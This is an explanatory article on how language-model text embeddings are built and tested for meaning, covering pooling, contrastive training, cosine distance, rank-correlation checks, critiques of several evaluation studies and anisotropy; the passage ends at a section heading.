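# Testing whether text embeddings from language models capture meaning: cosine distances, analogy parallelograms and multidimensional scaling

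## What an embedding is and how the three checks work

A text embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a computer model produces for a word, a sentence or a longer passage. Engineers use embeddings to search documents, group texts by topic and recommend articles, and researchers use them to study how language models represent words and ideas. Both groups treat the distance between two vectors as a measure of how closely the texts are related. The usual rule, given in OpenAI's developer guide *Vector embeddings*, is that a smaller distance suggests a closer relationship.

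The individual numbers in an embedding are mostly uninterpretable, so the evidence that embeddings capture meaning comes from how the vectors lie relative to one another. People usually offer three checks. Texts with related meanings should have small cosine distances between them. Two word pairs with the same relation, such as man and woman and king and queen, should form a parallelogram. A two-dimensional map of the vectors should put things roughly where a person would expect them. How strongly passing these checks supports the claim depends a good deal on which vectors the tester used and how the model came to produce them.

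### From text to vector

A language model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with an ID number. Each ID corresponds to a row in a large table, and that row is the token's starting vector wherever the token occurs. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from other tokens, so "bank" ends up with different vectors beside "river" and beside "loan". *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, describes the starting vector as only the beginning of this process. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state.

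A ten-token sentence now has ten vectors, but comparing it with another sentence requires a single vector. Pooling reduces the ten to one. Mean pooling averages the hidden states of all the tokens. Weighted mean pooling gives some tokens, usually the later ones, more weight in the average. Last-token pooling keeps only the hidden state of the final token. The reason for using it is that many language models have causal attention, where each token receives information only from the tokens before it, so only the final token has access to the whole text. *Compass-Embedding v4* (2026), which describes a model for online shopping, appends an end marker to every text for this reason and uses the marker's last hidden state as the embedding.

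EmbeddingGemma 2, an open model from Google, is a current example. Dua and Schechter Vera (2026) announced it on 6 October 2026 in a blog post of the same name. The technical report, *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026), describes how the model turns text into a vector. Token vectors of 512 numbers pass through 24 layers with attention in both directions. The model then averages the resulting hidden states, converts the average into 768 numbers with a linear projection, and rescales the result to length 1. A single word and a full page both become 768 numbers. Users can also put a short task label before the text, so the same sentence may get one vector as a search query and another as a document. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and text-embedding-3-large produce longer vectors, of 1,536 and 3,072 numbers by default.

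The choice of pooling method can change results a great deal. In *LLM-based Embeddings*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted sentence vectors from Llama-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, in several ways without further training. They tested each method on STSBenchmark, a set of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity, where a score of 1 would mean that the model ranks the pairs exactly as people do. Averaging hidden states over a selected set of layers scored 0.12, the last token of the last layer scored 0.46, and a weighted mean over the last layer scored 0.58. When they wrapped each sentence in a prompt that leads the model to sum it up in one word, the last token scored 0.75. The model's parameters were the same throughout, so a low score for "Llama-2 embeddings" may be due to the extraction method rather than the model. No pooling method is best in every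 setting. Weighted averaging beat the last token without a prompt, but *ReverseEOL* (2026) reports that last-token pooling works best with a one-word prompt.

### Contrastive training

Hidden states in an ordinary language model are a by-product of training it to predict the next token, a goal that only partly overlaps with representing what a sentence means. Zhang and colleagues give the example of two sentences, one about a merger and one about a surgical patient, that both end with somebody saying that something was "done". Just before the final word, the likely continuations are much the same, so training favors similar hidden states for both, even though a business deal and an operation have little in common.

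Developers of dedicated embedding models deal with this by training for similarity directly, usually with contrastive training. They collect pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, and adjust the model so that matching texts have a higher cosine similarity than mismatched ones. *Bottleneck Tokens for Unified Multimodal Retrieval* (2026) gives the standard form of the objective. For a query q with matching text p, in a batch of candidate texts p₁, p₂ and so on (p among them), the loss is

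loss = −log [ exp(s(q, p)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(q, pⱼ)/τ) ]

where s is the similarity and τ, the temperature, is a small positive number that controls how sharply the loss responds to differences. Training lowers this loss, averaged over the batch.

Suppose there are two candidates and τ is 0.05. If the matching text has similarity 0.8 and the other 0.6, the fraction is about 0.98 and the loss about 0.02. If both have similarity 0.6, the fraction is one half and the loss rises to 0.69. Similarities of 0.3 and 0.1 give the same loss as 0.8 and 0.6, because only the gap matters. The objective alone therefore doesn't fix the absolute scale, and a cosine similarity of 0.6 may indicate a close match in one model and an unrelated pair in another. Schechter Vera and colleagues add a separate penalty to EmbeddingGemma 2's training to calibrate the absolute scores for tasks that need a cut-off.

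The objective also leaves much of the geometry unspecified. *Bottleneck Tokens for Unified Multimodal Retrieval* notes that it specifies which texts should be close but not how to compress information into the vector. The formula doesn't require the step from "man" to "woman" to be parallel to the step from "king" to "queen". If parallelograms appear in a contrastively trained model, they come from something else, perhaps the language model that training started from.

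The training pairs determine which texts count as "belonging together". The data for EmbeddingGemma 2's first training stage include question answering, sentence similarity, code retrieval and web search, and a question does not mean the same thing as its answer. *Neurograf v1* (2026), which describes a family of Romanian language models, warns that a model trained on its pairs can use shortcuts such as shared vocabulary, names and local phrasing, as well as deeper equivalence of meaning.

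Contrastive training is still standard in late 2026, but it is rarely used alone. Google's team first trained EmbeddingGemma 2 mostly by distillation, which means matching the vectors of a larger model, and then switched to a contrastive stage. In a test on an intermediate version, the contrastive stage raised the overall score on a benchmark of images, video and documents from 52.3 to 55.5, while a comparable amount of extra distillation left it at 52.3. The contrastive stage also included a term that spreads the vectors out to counter anisotropy, their tendency to crowd into a narrow cone. *OpenEmbed* (Xie, 2026) also combines contrastive learning with distillation, on 51 million pairs.

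### Four kinds of embedding

Researchers use the word "embedding" for at least four different objects, and a result about one of them need not hold for another.

*Static word vectors* are the oldest kind. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe assign each word one vector based on the words that occur near it in a large body of text, so "bank" has the same vector whether it refers to rivers or loans. This works because words used in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, as Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean — Sort Of* explains. "Dog" and "cat" both fit a sentence about hiring a pet sitter, but "chair" does not. However, *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) points out that co-occurrence captures relatedness rather than similarity. "Coffee" and "cup" are related because they occur together, but they don't mean similar things.

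*Input token vectors* are the rows of the table at the bottom of a language model. They too are fixed whatever the context, but the model learns them while learning to predict text, and they often stand for fragments of words. Each has 4,096 numbers in Meta's Llama 3 and 12,288 in GPT-3. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) clusters these vectors, inspects the clusters by hand and compares them with psycholinguistic measures. It finds that the vectors carry a range of semantic information even before later layers process them. WordLlama, a lightweight text embedding model mentioned in *StaRSE* (2026), reuses the input token vectors of Llama models.

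*Pooled hidden states* come from the later layers of a language model and depend on context. *From Prerequisites to Predictions* (2026) runs the same experiment separately on input token vectors and on last-layer hidden states. Both have 768 numbers in the model it examines, so their format doesn't distinguish them. But an input token vector is a row of the table and gives the token's fixed position in the vocabulary, while a hidden state reflects the whole preceding text.

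*Outputs of embedding models* are the vectors that services such as OpenAI's return. Developers train the distances between these vectors directly, usually on sentences and longer passages, which causes problems when testing single words. *One Word Is Not Enough* suggests that isolated words may fall outside what such models were trained on. Placing a short instruction before the word, such as "Represent the semantic concept:", improved scores by 0.04 to 0.73, depending on the model. A model with 8 billion parameters did poorly on bare words, while one with 110 million handled them well. A model may therefore fail a word test because of the format of the input.

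### Cosine similarity and cosine distance

The cosine similarity of two vectors x and y is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, and ‖x‖ is the length of x, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Cosine distance is one minus cosine similarity, so it runs from 0 to 2.

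If x = (3, 4) and y = (4, 3), their dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, and each vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5. The cosine similarity is therefore 24/25 = 0.96, and the cosine distance is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. Doubling x to (6, 8) doubles both the dot product and the length of x, so the similarity stays at 0.96. Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, gives this as one reason the measure is popular for text: repeating a document's contents several times hardly changes its information, and with word counts it changes only the length of the vector.

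Ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance does depend on length, but for vectors of length 1 the two measures amount to nearly the same thing. Expanding the square gives

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2(x · y) = 2 − 2cos(x, y) = 2(1 − cos(x, y))

In the example, rescaling to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Their squared distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, which is twice the cosine distance of 0.04. The two measures rise and fall together, so they rank a text's neighbours in the same order. OpenAI's guide makes the same point about OpenAI's vectors, which all have length 1. Because of this relationship, Schubert calls it a myth that cosine similarity is better suited to high-dimensional data.

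Cosine and Euclidean distance are not equivalent for vectors of unequal length, which static word vectors and raw hidden states generally are, so the two measures can pick different nearest neighbours. For example, the cosine distance from (1, 0) is 0 to (10, 0) and 0.29 to (1, 1), which makes (10, 0) the nearer point. The Euclidean distances are 9 and 1, which makes (1, 1) nearer.

Cosine distance is not a distance in the strict mathematical sense because it breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour through a third point can never be shorter than the direct route. For example, if three vectors of length 1 point at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, each neighbouring pair has cosine distance 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. The outer pair has cosine distance 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. The route through the middle vector therefore has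 length 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is shorter than the direct distance of 1.5.

Straight-line distances obey the triangle inequality in any number of dimensions, so any map of these three points has to distort at least one of their cosine distances (0.5, 0.5 and 1.5). Schubert lists two alternatives that obey the inequality: the angle itself (60, 60 and 120 degrees in the example) and the Euclidean distance between the rescaled vectors (1, 1 and about 1.73).

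### The three checks

The cosine check compares the cosine distances between texts with people's judgments of how related the texts are. A researcher might simply confirm that "dog" is nearer to "cat" than to "chair", or, more carefully, collect human ratings for many pairs and measure how well the distances agree with them. Passing the check is meant to support the claim that texts with closer vectors are closer in meaning.

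The parallelogram check takes four words where A is to B as C is to D, computes B − A + C from their embeddings, and tests whether the result is close to D. With man, king, woman and queen, it tests whether king − man + woman is close to queen. A pass is meant to show that the model represents a relation, such as the one between male and female titles, as roughly the same offset (the difference between two embeddings) wherever it occurs.

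In the map check, the tester reduces the vectors to two dimensions and compares the resulting map with what people know about the subject. The tester often uses multidimensional scaling (MDS), which places items so that distances on the map approximate the distances between their vectors. If a map of emotions runs from pleasant to unpleasant, for example, the tester infers that the vectors reflect how people organise the whole domain. OpenAI's guide has an informal example that uses t-SNE, another mapping method, to plot 1,000 reviews of food products, coloured by star rating. The guide describes roughly three clusters, one of them mostly negative. It is hard to say whether this passes the check, since nobody stated beforehand what the map should look like.

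### Three claims a passed check might support

The most modest claim is that texts people judge to be similar tend to have vectors that are close together. Human ratings can establish this for the kind of text tested, and that may be enough for search or clustering, but it does not explain why the vectors agree with the ratings. It also leaves open whether close vectors reflect similarity or relatedness. *One Word Is Not Enough* reports that MEN, a word list scored for relatedness, is easier for models than SimLex-999, which is scored for similarity specifically.

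A stronger claim is that the vectors encode particular relations, such as "is the capital of" or "is hotter than". Correlation with similarity ratings cannot show this, because a single distance measures only how far apart two items are, not in what respect they differ. The evidence has to come from the directions between vectors. If the vectors encode a relation, the same offset from one item's vector to the other's should appear across many pairs with that relation, including pairs not used to find the offset, and should not appear in pairs with a different relation.

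The strongest claim is that the model itself uses the geometry, meaning that its output depends on these distances or directions. The three checks can't establish this, because they only measure vectors the model has already computed, and a pattern in those vectors could have no effect on what the model does next. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* shows that the input token vectors contain semantic information, and how far later layers rely on it is a separate question. Answering it requires an intervention, such as shifting a hidden state along the supposed direction and seeing whether the model's answer changes as predicted. The question hardly arises for the output of a dedicated embedding model, because the vector is the last thing the model computes. Any use of the geometry comes afterwards, in other software such as a search engine that sorts documents by cosine similarity.

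### Spearman correlation, permutation tests and baselines

Most careful versions of the cosine check report a Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings of the same items. If there are n items and no ties, and d is the difference between an item's two ranks, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)). Suppose people rank four text pairs 1, 2, 3, 4 from most to least similar, and a model ranks the same pairs 1, 3, 2, 4. Two pairs are off by one place each, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Papers often multiply the correlation by 100.

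Spearman correlation compares only the order of the similarities. A model that gives the four pairs cosine similarities of 0.91, 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88 scores a perfect 1 if people rank the pairs the same way, even if they consider the first pair synonymous and the last unrelated. This suits contrastively trained models, whose absolute similarities may be arbitrary, but a high correlation does not justify a fixed threshold for "same meaning".

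A rank correlation of 0.8 is weak evidence when there are only four items. In a permutation test, the tester shuffles the labels, recomputes the result, and counts how often the shuffled data do at least as well as the real data. Four items have 24 possible orders, of which one gives a correlation of 1 and three give 0.8, so a random ranking does at least this well one time in six. The same test works for parallelograms, by shuffling which word goes with which, and for maps, by shuffling the names of the points. It matters most for maps, because people are good at finding sense in a picture after the fact.

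Even if a result isn't due to chance, something much simpler than a grasp of meaning could have produced it. To check for this, a tester needs a baseline, which is a simpler method run on the same items. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) compares the hidden-state similarities of language models with those of FastText, a set of static word vectors of 300 numbers each, and of BERT, a much older contextual model. If FastText does as well as the language models, the result doesn't require a large language model.

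A baseline can also remove one feature of the text at a time. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) measures how similarly different models arrange the same words. As a control, it pools the words from six context templates and redistributes them at random, which keeps the words and the positions but destroys the sense of the sentences. Any similarity that remains cannot come from the meaning of the context. The obvious control for the cosine check is cruder. It counts the words that two texts share, so it passes any test in which related pairs share more words than unrelated pairs.

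## The "chair" check and a blind rating of 200 text pairs

People who want to use embeddings often try them first on a few examples with obvious answers. Sankar and Sen, engineers at the Indian Institute of Science, did this with OpenAI's text-embedding-3 in *A Novel Mathematical Framework for Objective Characterization of Ideas* (2024). They wanted to measure how varied a large batch of product ideas is without having experts read them all, which only works if ideas with distant vectors really are different. To check this, they tried the model on ten words and four sentences, then compared its output with the ratings of 30 designers. The designers' ratings are by far the best of this evidence, but Sankar and Sen state their firmest conclusions after the word and sentence tests.

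### Ten words

Sankar and Sen compared "chair" with nine words that they had sorted by their own judgment into three groups: very similar ("seat", "sofa" and "bench"), moderately similar ("desk", "table" and "cushion") and hardly similar ("light", "monitor" and "fan"). The similarities to "chair" were 0.3 to 0.45 for the first group, 0 to 0.25 for the second and 0 to 0.1 for the third. Sankar and Sen write that these results "conclusively demonstrate" that embeddings capture semantic similarity.

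The printed ranges for the desk group and the light group overlap, so a word such as "desk" could have scored lower than "fan". However, the desk group's lower limit is printed as "0.", so a digit may be missing. If the true figure was above 0.1, the ranges don't overlap. In the printed figures, all three seats scored above all six other words. A random ranking would put the three seats on top one time in 84, because there are 84 ways to pick three words out of nine. This is reasonable evidence against pure luck, assuming nobody tried other words first.

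The scores are also not raw cosines. Sankar and Sen computed cosine similarities and then "normalized" them, without giving a formula. A common method, min–max scaling, turns the lowest similarity in a table into 0 and the highest into 1:

scaled = (s − min) / (max − min)

Suppose they used this method and the highest value was 1, the similarity of each word to itself. If the lowest cosine in the table was 0.1, a scaled score of 0.3 corresponds to a cosine of 0.37. If the lowest was 0.4, the same score corresponds to 0.58. Scaling keeps the order of the words, so the seats still come first. A score near zero for "fan" would mean only that "fan" was near the bottom of this table, not that its vector was at right angles to the vector for "chair".

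Spelling doesn't explain the result. If the nine words were ranked by how many letters they share with "chair", "cushion" would come first, with three. A static model such as word2vec or GloVe might well produce the same ranking as text-embedding-3, though. Sankar and Sen did not compare it with one, so we can't tell whether passing their word test takes more than a static model.

### Four sentences and a word count

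For their sentence test, Sankar and Sen compared "The chair was designed with ergonomic features to ensure user comfort" with three other sentences, again chosen to be very, moderately and barely similar to it. The normalised similarities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.02, in the order they expected, and they again call the result conclusive.

Counting the distinct words that each sentence shares with the reference gives this:

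| Sentence | Normalised similarity | Words shared with the reference | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The seat incorporates ergonomic principles to maximize comfort." | 0.6 | the, ergonomic, to, comfort | 4 |
| "The desk was built to provide ample workspace and adjustable height." | 0.3 | the, was, to | 3 |
| "The light uses LED technology to provide energy-efficient lighting." | 0.02 | the, to | 2 |

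Counting shared words gives the same order as the embedding model, and it doesn't require knowing what words like "ergonomic" mean. Dividing the count by the number of distinct words in the two sentences combined, to remove the advantage of long sentences, doesn't change the order (0.27, 0.16 and 0.11).

A random ranking would pass one time in six, because three sentences have six possible orders and only one matches the expected order. The correct order is the best possible result, so no test on three sentences can give stronger evidence than this.

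The word count separates the desk from the light only because of the word "was". Without "the", "was" and "to", the counts are 2, 0 and 0, so the desk and the light tie. The embedding model correctly puts the desk above the light, but a random guess would be right half the time.

A better test would use sentences for which word overlap and meaning predict different rankings. "The chair was late to the meeting with the user group" shares six distinct words with the reference sentence but is about a person, while "This stool keeps your back from aching" shares none but means much the same thing. If a model consistently ranks the stool sentence closer to the reference, across many such pairs, word overlap can't be the reason. Sankar and Sen's four sentences don't include a conflict of this kind.

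### Thirty designers and twelve groups of ideas

The designer test is much stronger. Sankar and Sen used a chatbot to write 100 ideas for each of six design problems, such as drying an umbrella while travelling or disinfecting shoes. They embedded the ideas, reduced the vectors to a two-dimensional plot, and used a program to mark dense groups of points as clusters. They then drew two reference ideas at random from each set of 100. They grouped each reference with one idea from the same cluster, one from a neighbouring cluster and one from a distant cluster, which made 12 groups of four.

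Thirty designers, each with more than five years of experience, compared a group's three ideas with its reference. They labelled each idea "very similar", "somewhat similar" or "very different", without knowing which cluster it came from. In one group, the reference was a disinfecting powder for shoes. The idea from the same cluster was a quick-drying disinfectant spray, the idea from the neighbouring cluster was a bubble bath for shoes, and the idea from the distant cluster was a robot that cleans and polishes shoes.

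Sankar and Sen took the most common label for each idea. In 10 of the 12 groups, these labels matched the cluster order. In the other two, most designers found the idea from the neighbouring cluster more similar than the one from the same cluster. The most common label for the distant idea was "very different" in all 12 groups.

If the designers' labels had nothing to do with the clusters, each group would have a one in six chance of matching, and about two of the 12 would match by luck. The chance of 10 or more matches would be less than one in a million.

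Word overlap doesn't explain the result either. Applying the same word count to the ideas' titles and descriptions produces the cluster order in only two of the 12 groups, the average for random guessing. All four ideas in a group also address the same design problem, so identifying the general topic would not be enough to order them. This result is the paper's best evidence that text-embedding-3 picks up differences in meaning that people recognise.

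Still, Sankar and Sen's choice of ideas made agreement easier. They took one idea from close by, one from further away and one from the far side of the plot, and left out everything in between. Similarly, a thermometer that reads correctly in ice water, a warm bath and a boiling kettle does respond to temperature, but it may be useless for telling 20 degrees from 22. Pairs at intermediate distances would have been harder, and so would two ideas from the same cluster at slightly different distances from the reference.

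The format also helped. With three ideas and three labels, a designer might use each label once, which turns the task into ranking the ideas. The paper lists the near idea as A, the neighbouring one as B and the distant one as C in every group, and does not mention shuffling them. If the questionnaire used the same order, some designers may have noticed the pattern. Using the most common label can also hide a lot of disagreement, since 11 votes out of 30 win when the other two labels get 10 and 9.

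These limits affect Sankar and Sen's next step, which is to score how thinly the ideas are spread inside each cluster, using the cluster's area on the plot. That score relies on small distances between neighbouring points, and the designers never compared ideas at that scale.

A further experiment with 40 design students gives little evidence about whether the embeddings capture meaning. The students received printed plots with coloured clusters, were told that each cluster contained similar ideas, and marked ten points each. They mostly spread their choices over the clusters, but they never saw the text of the ideas, so they would have done the same if the clusters had been meaningless.

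### Two hundred pairs, rated blind

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three copies of a language model talk to one another for 1,000 rounds without a set topic. The models kept using new words, but the embeddings of their conversation soon stopped moving away from where they had started. On average, the text of the last 500 rounds was at a cosine distance of only 0.192 from that of the first ten. The researchers conclude that such conversations run out of new meaning. This conclusion, too, depends on the assumption that cosine distances, here from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, track what the text is about.

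To test this, they used 15 long conversations, cut into 1,500 stretches of ten rounds each. They computed the cosine distance for all 1,124,250 possible pairs of stretches, divided the pairs into fifths from nearest to furthest, and drew 40 at random from each fifth. No stretch appeared in more than one of the 200 pairs.

Each fifth holds the same number of pairs, so a sample with 40 from each has roughly the same spread of distances as the full set. It includes the intermediate cases that the designer test left out, and it avoids overweighting the extremes, which would have raised the correlation.

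Two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, then rated each pair for similarity of overall meaning, from 1 to 5, and overlap of main topic, from 1 to 3. They saw only the text, with no vectors, distances or information about which model had written it. Their instructions were to judge ideas, claims and arguments rather than shared wording, and included a note that two texts on the same topic can make very different points.

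Greater distance should go with lower similarity, so a good result is a Spearman correlation close to −1:

| Rater | Distance and overall meaning | Distance and topic overlap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.861 | −0.751 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.717 | −0.731 |
| Average of the two | −0.856 | −0.765 |

With 200 pairs, unrelated rankings would rarely give a correlation beyond 0.14 in either direction, so chance does not explain the observed correlation. The raters were also consistent. They gave identical meaning scores to 68 percent of the pairs, and when they scored 20 pairs again with the two texts swapped, each rater largely repeated its earlier scores.

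The blind rating is a far better test than the "chair" check. Kong and colleagues selected the pairs by a fixed rule, covered the whole range of distances and reported a number that could have come out badly. One weakness is that they pooled all 15 conversations. Only about 6.6 percent of the possible pairs come from the same conversation, so a sample of 200 should contain about 13 of them. The rest compare texts from different conversations, often by different models, and these texts may differ in obvious ways.

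The paper's central claim, though, is about movement within a conversation. Distances there may cover a much narrower range, and a measure that separates conversations well could still be poor at ranking small shifts within one. Kong and colleagues' cluster analysis supports this concern, because the groups it found in each model's embeddings mostly followed which conversation a stretch of text came from and had little to do with whether it came early or late.

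### What model raters can establish

The ratings show that the distances are not arbitrary. Two models from different companies separately rated the pairs from the text alone, and both put them in much the same order as the distances did. The agreement is therefore unlikely to come from one model's quirks.

Kong and colleagues used no human raters, so their results don't show whether people would agree. Language models and embedding models learn from similar kinds of text and may share biases that people don't have. If both rate two discussions as similar because they use the same vocabulary, they will agree with each other and both be wrong. The instruction to ignore shared wording may reduce this problem, but there is no guarantee that a model follows it. Kong and colleagues do not report a count of shared words for the 200 pairs, which would have helped to check this.

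Distances from an OpenAI embedding model agree better with the OpenAI rater, GPT-5.6 Sol (−0.861), than with Anthropic's (−0.717), and the 95 percent confidence intervals don't overlap. Shared training data could be the cause, but so could a simpler difference, such as GPT-5.6 Sol spreading its scores more evenly over the five-point scale, and two raters are too few to tell.

Some evidence suggests that model ratings resemble human ones, at least for short texts. In *The Embedder's Dilemma*, El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee (2026) asked ten language models to rate the similarity of sentence pairs that people had already rated. On STSBenchmark, ratings from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a Spearman correlation of 0.926 with the human ratings.

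Earlier results were less favourable. In *HUME*, El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2025) gave nine somewhat older language models the same rating, classification and ranking tasks as human annotators. The highest average they report for the models is 76.1 percent, compared with 81.2 for the people. Neither study used texts like Kong and colleagues' ten-round discussions, which can run to many pages. Both models and people may judge long, rambling conversations less well than single sentences.

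### Graded human ratings

STSBenchmark (STS-B) and a similar dataset, SICK-R, are large-scale versions of the four-sentence check. Together they contain thousands of sentence pairs that people have rated on a scale up to 5. A model's score is the Spearman correlation between its cosine similarities and those ratings. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026), a practical guide, points out that the task is symmetric because both texts are ordinary sentences, whereas a search engine has to match a short query with a long document.

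The blind rating avoids the worst weaknesses of the "chair" check. The tester doesn't choose the examples, people set the answers in advance, and there are too many pairs for luck to matter much. The scale is graded, so a model gets little credit for telling near-copies from unrelated sentences if it ranks the pairs in between poorly.

The scores in *The Embedder's Dilemma*, published in August 2026, show how well current systems do. El Assadi and colleagues ran every system on the same fixed samples of the two benchmarks. The figures are correlations multiplied by 100:

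| System | How it judges a pair | STS-B | SICK-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best embedding model on each benchmark | cosine similarity | 94.9 | 91.1 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | cosine similarity | 93.4 | 88.4 |
| Octen-8B | cosine similarity | 93.2 | 87.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | reads both sentences and rates them | 92.6 | 86.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | reads both sentences and rates them | 91.7 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | reads both sentences and rates them | 89.6 | 76.4 |

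The embedding models do at least as well as large language models that process both sentences together. Over all ten similarity datasets in the study, the best embedding model averaged 88.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 88.5, a difference well within statistical noise. This is impressive because an embedding model has to turn each sentence into a vector without access to the one it will be compared with, and a test on four sentences about furniture could not have shown it.

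The baseline on STS-B is fairly high. *TextME* (2026) reports a score of 72.3 for CLIP, a model that learned to match captions with pictures. In the tests of pooling methods, Llama-2 reached about 75 with a one-word prompt and no similarity training. A score in the low seventies is therefore unremarkable, and dedicated training adds another 20 points.

Scores from different papers may not be comparable. *ReverseEOL* uses its own evaluation code for these datasets because the standard benchmark software differs in some details and gives inconsistent results. Language matters even more, since a model that works well in English may be considerably less reliable in a smaller language. *Approaches to Semantic Textual Similarity in Slovak Language* (2026) tests text-embedding-3-large, the model used in the 200-pair study, on Slovak data. The model's correlation with human ratings was 0.756 on STS-B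 and 0.718 on SICK. GPT-4, asked to rate the pairs directly, did slightly better, with 0.780 and 0.740.

Gains at the top of the scale are hard to interpret. In *HUME*, annotators rated samples of 30 to 50 pairs from several similarity datasets, and El Assadi and colleagues scored the annotators the same way as the models. On the English datasets, people averaged about 83 and the best embedding model averaged 88.5.

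The model's higher score doesn't mean it understands the sentences better than people do. The benchmark's answer for each pair is an average over several raters, which smooths out the quirks in any one person's ratings. The annotators' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.58 to 0.77. Where people disagree this much, a model can gain points by learning how the original raters tended to use the scale. El Assadi and colleagues warn that developers may end up optimizing for these habits instead of better representations of meaning. On Arabic, people scored higher than the best model, 67.5 to 40.9.

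### One number for many kinds of similarity

Even perfect agreement between the embedding distances and the ratings would not show whether two texts share a topic, a claim, a tone or just a set of words. A sentence and its negation have the same topic but opposite claims, and a rater has to combine both facts into one score. The raters in Kong and colleagues' study scored meaning and topic separately, but the embedding gave only one distance per pair, which correlated well with both scores.

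Testing embeddings on physical quantities avoids the argument over what similarity means, since "1 meter" and "100 centimeters" are exactly the same length. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) tested whether 24 embedding models gave more similar vectors to expressions for closer lengths, masses, volumes and times. For example, "2 meters" should be closer to "2.5 meters" than to "7 meters". The models got 68 percent of these comparisons right on average, and the best got 75 percent. Guessing would get half right.

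Some of the errors seem to come from similar spelling. In both models that Opitz and Michail examine most closely, "2.5 meters" is more similar to "7.5 meters", which shares more characters with it, than to "3 meters", which is closer in value. The influence of spelling varies a lot between models. For a small EmbeddingGemma model, similarity followed shared characters much more closely than numerical closeness (51.6 against 3.3 on their measure of association). For all-mpnet-base-v2, an older and very popular model, the two were almost equal, at 27.7 and 26.1.

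Cosine similarity gives every dimension the same weight, so it could miss information that the vectors do contain. Opitz and Michail tested this by fitting new weights to the dimensions on some of the pairs and trying them on the rest. Accuracy rose only from 66.9 to 68.4 percent on average, so a linear reweighting, at least, does not recover the missing information.

Agreement with human ratings also doesn't reliably predict how well a model handles quantities. In *The Embedder's Dilemma*, Qwen3-Embedding-4B averages 88.8 on the similarity datasets and BGE-M3 averages 80.4, a large gap for these benchmarks. Yet both models get 69.9 percent of Opitz and Michail's measurement comparisons right.

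## Nineteen embedding models and the dimensions that spoil cosine similarity

The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. Adding (0, 0, 3) to both gives (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3), which have a dot product of 9 and a length of √10 each, so their cosine similarity is 9/10 = 0.9. The difference between the two vectors hasn't changed, but the raw cosine would now make them look nearly identical.

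More generally, if two vectors of length 1 have cosine similarity c, and each gains the same perpendicular vector of length m, their new similarity is

(c + m²) / (1 + m²)

With m = 3, similarities that ran from −1 to 1 now run from 0.8 to 1. The result still rises with c, so the pairs keep their order and the Spearman correlation with human ratings stays the same. The shift is also easy to undo by subtracting the average of all the embeddings, which contains the vector that every text shares.

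A different defect does change the order. Suppose the first two numbers of an embedding represent a text's topic, and the third is irrelevant but large, equal to 3 for half the texts and −3 for the other half. Texts A = (1, 0, 3) and B = (1, 0, −3) have the same topic, but their cosine similarity is −0.8. Text C = (0, 1, 3) has a different topic, but its similarity to A is 0.9. Subtracting the average doesn't help, because the third number already averages zero. Its high variance, meaning how much it differs from text to text, causes the problem.

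Researchers use the word anisotropy for both conditions, although only the second spoils a ranking.

### From narrow cones to rogue dimensions

*All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) found both conditions in static word vectors. The average of all word2vec vectors had a length of 0.69, about a third of the typical word vector's 2.04. After subtracting the average, much of what remained lay along a few leading principal components, the directions, at right angles to each other, along which the vectors vary most. These directions largely reflected how common a word is. Removing the average and then two or three of the 300 directions raised the correlation with human word ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons, by 1.7 points out of 100 on average.

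*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average cosine similarity between language models' hidden states for randomly chosen words. If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the average would be 0. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in the middle layers and almost 1 in the last layer.

We can't tell from this average which of the two conditions is present. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, separated them by splitting the cosine into one contribution per dimension. In one late layer of XLNet, another language model, a single dimension out of 768 supplied 99.6 percent of the average similarity between random tokens. They called such dimensions "rogue" and tested whether they also affect which pairs come out as similar. After they removed one dimension from a late layer of BERT, the new cosines accounted for only about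 5 percent of the variation in the old ones, so that dimension had largely determined which words counted as similar.

Rogue dimensions often responded to full stops or to the first position in the text. Setting them to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the model's predictions, so cosine similarity mostly measured dimensions that had little effect on those predictions. Subtracting the average from each dimension brought most models closer to human ratings of word similarity, but it failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions vary too much. Also dividing each dimension by its standard deviation, so that all of them vary equally, worked better.

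### When another measure does better

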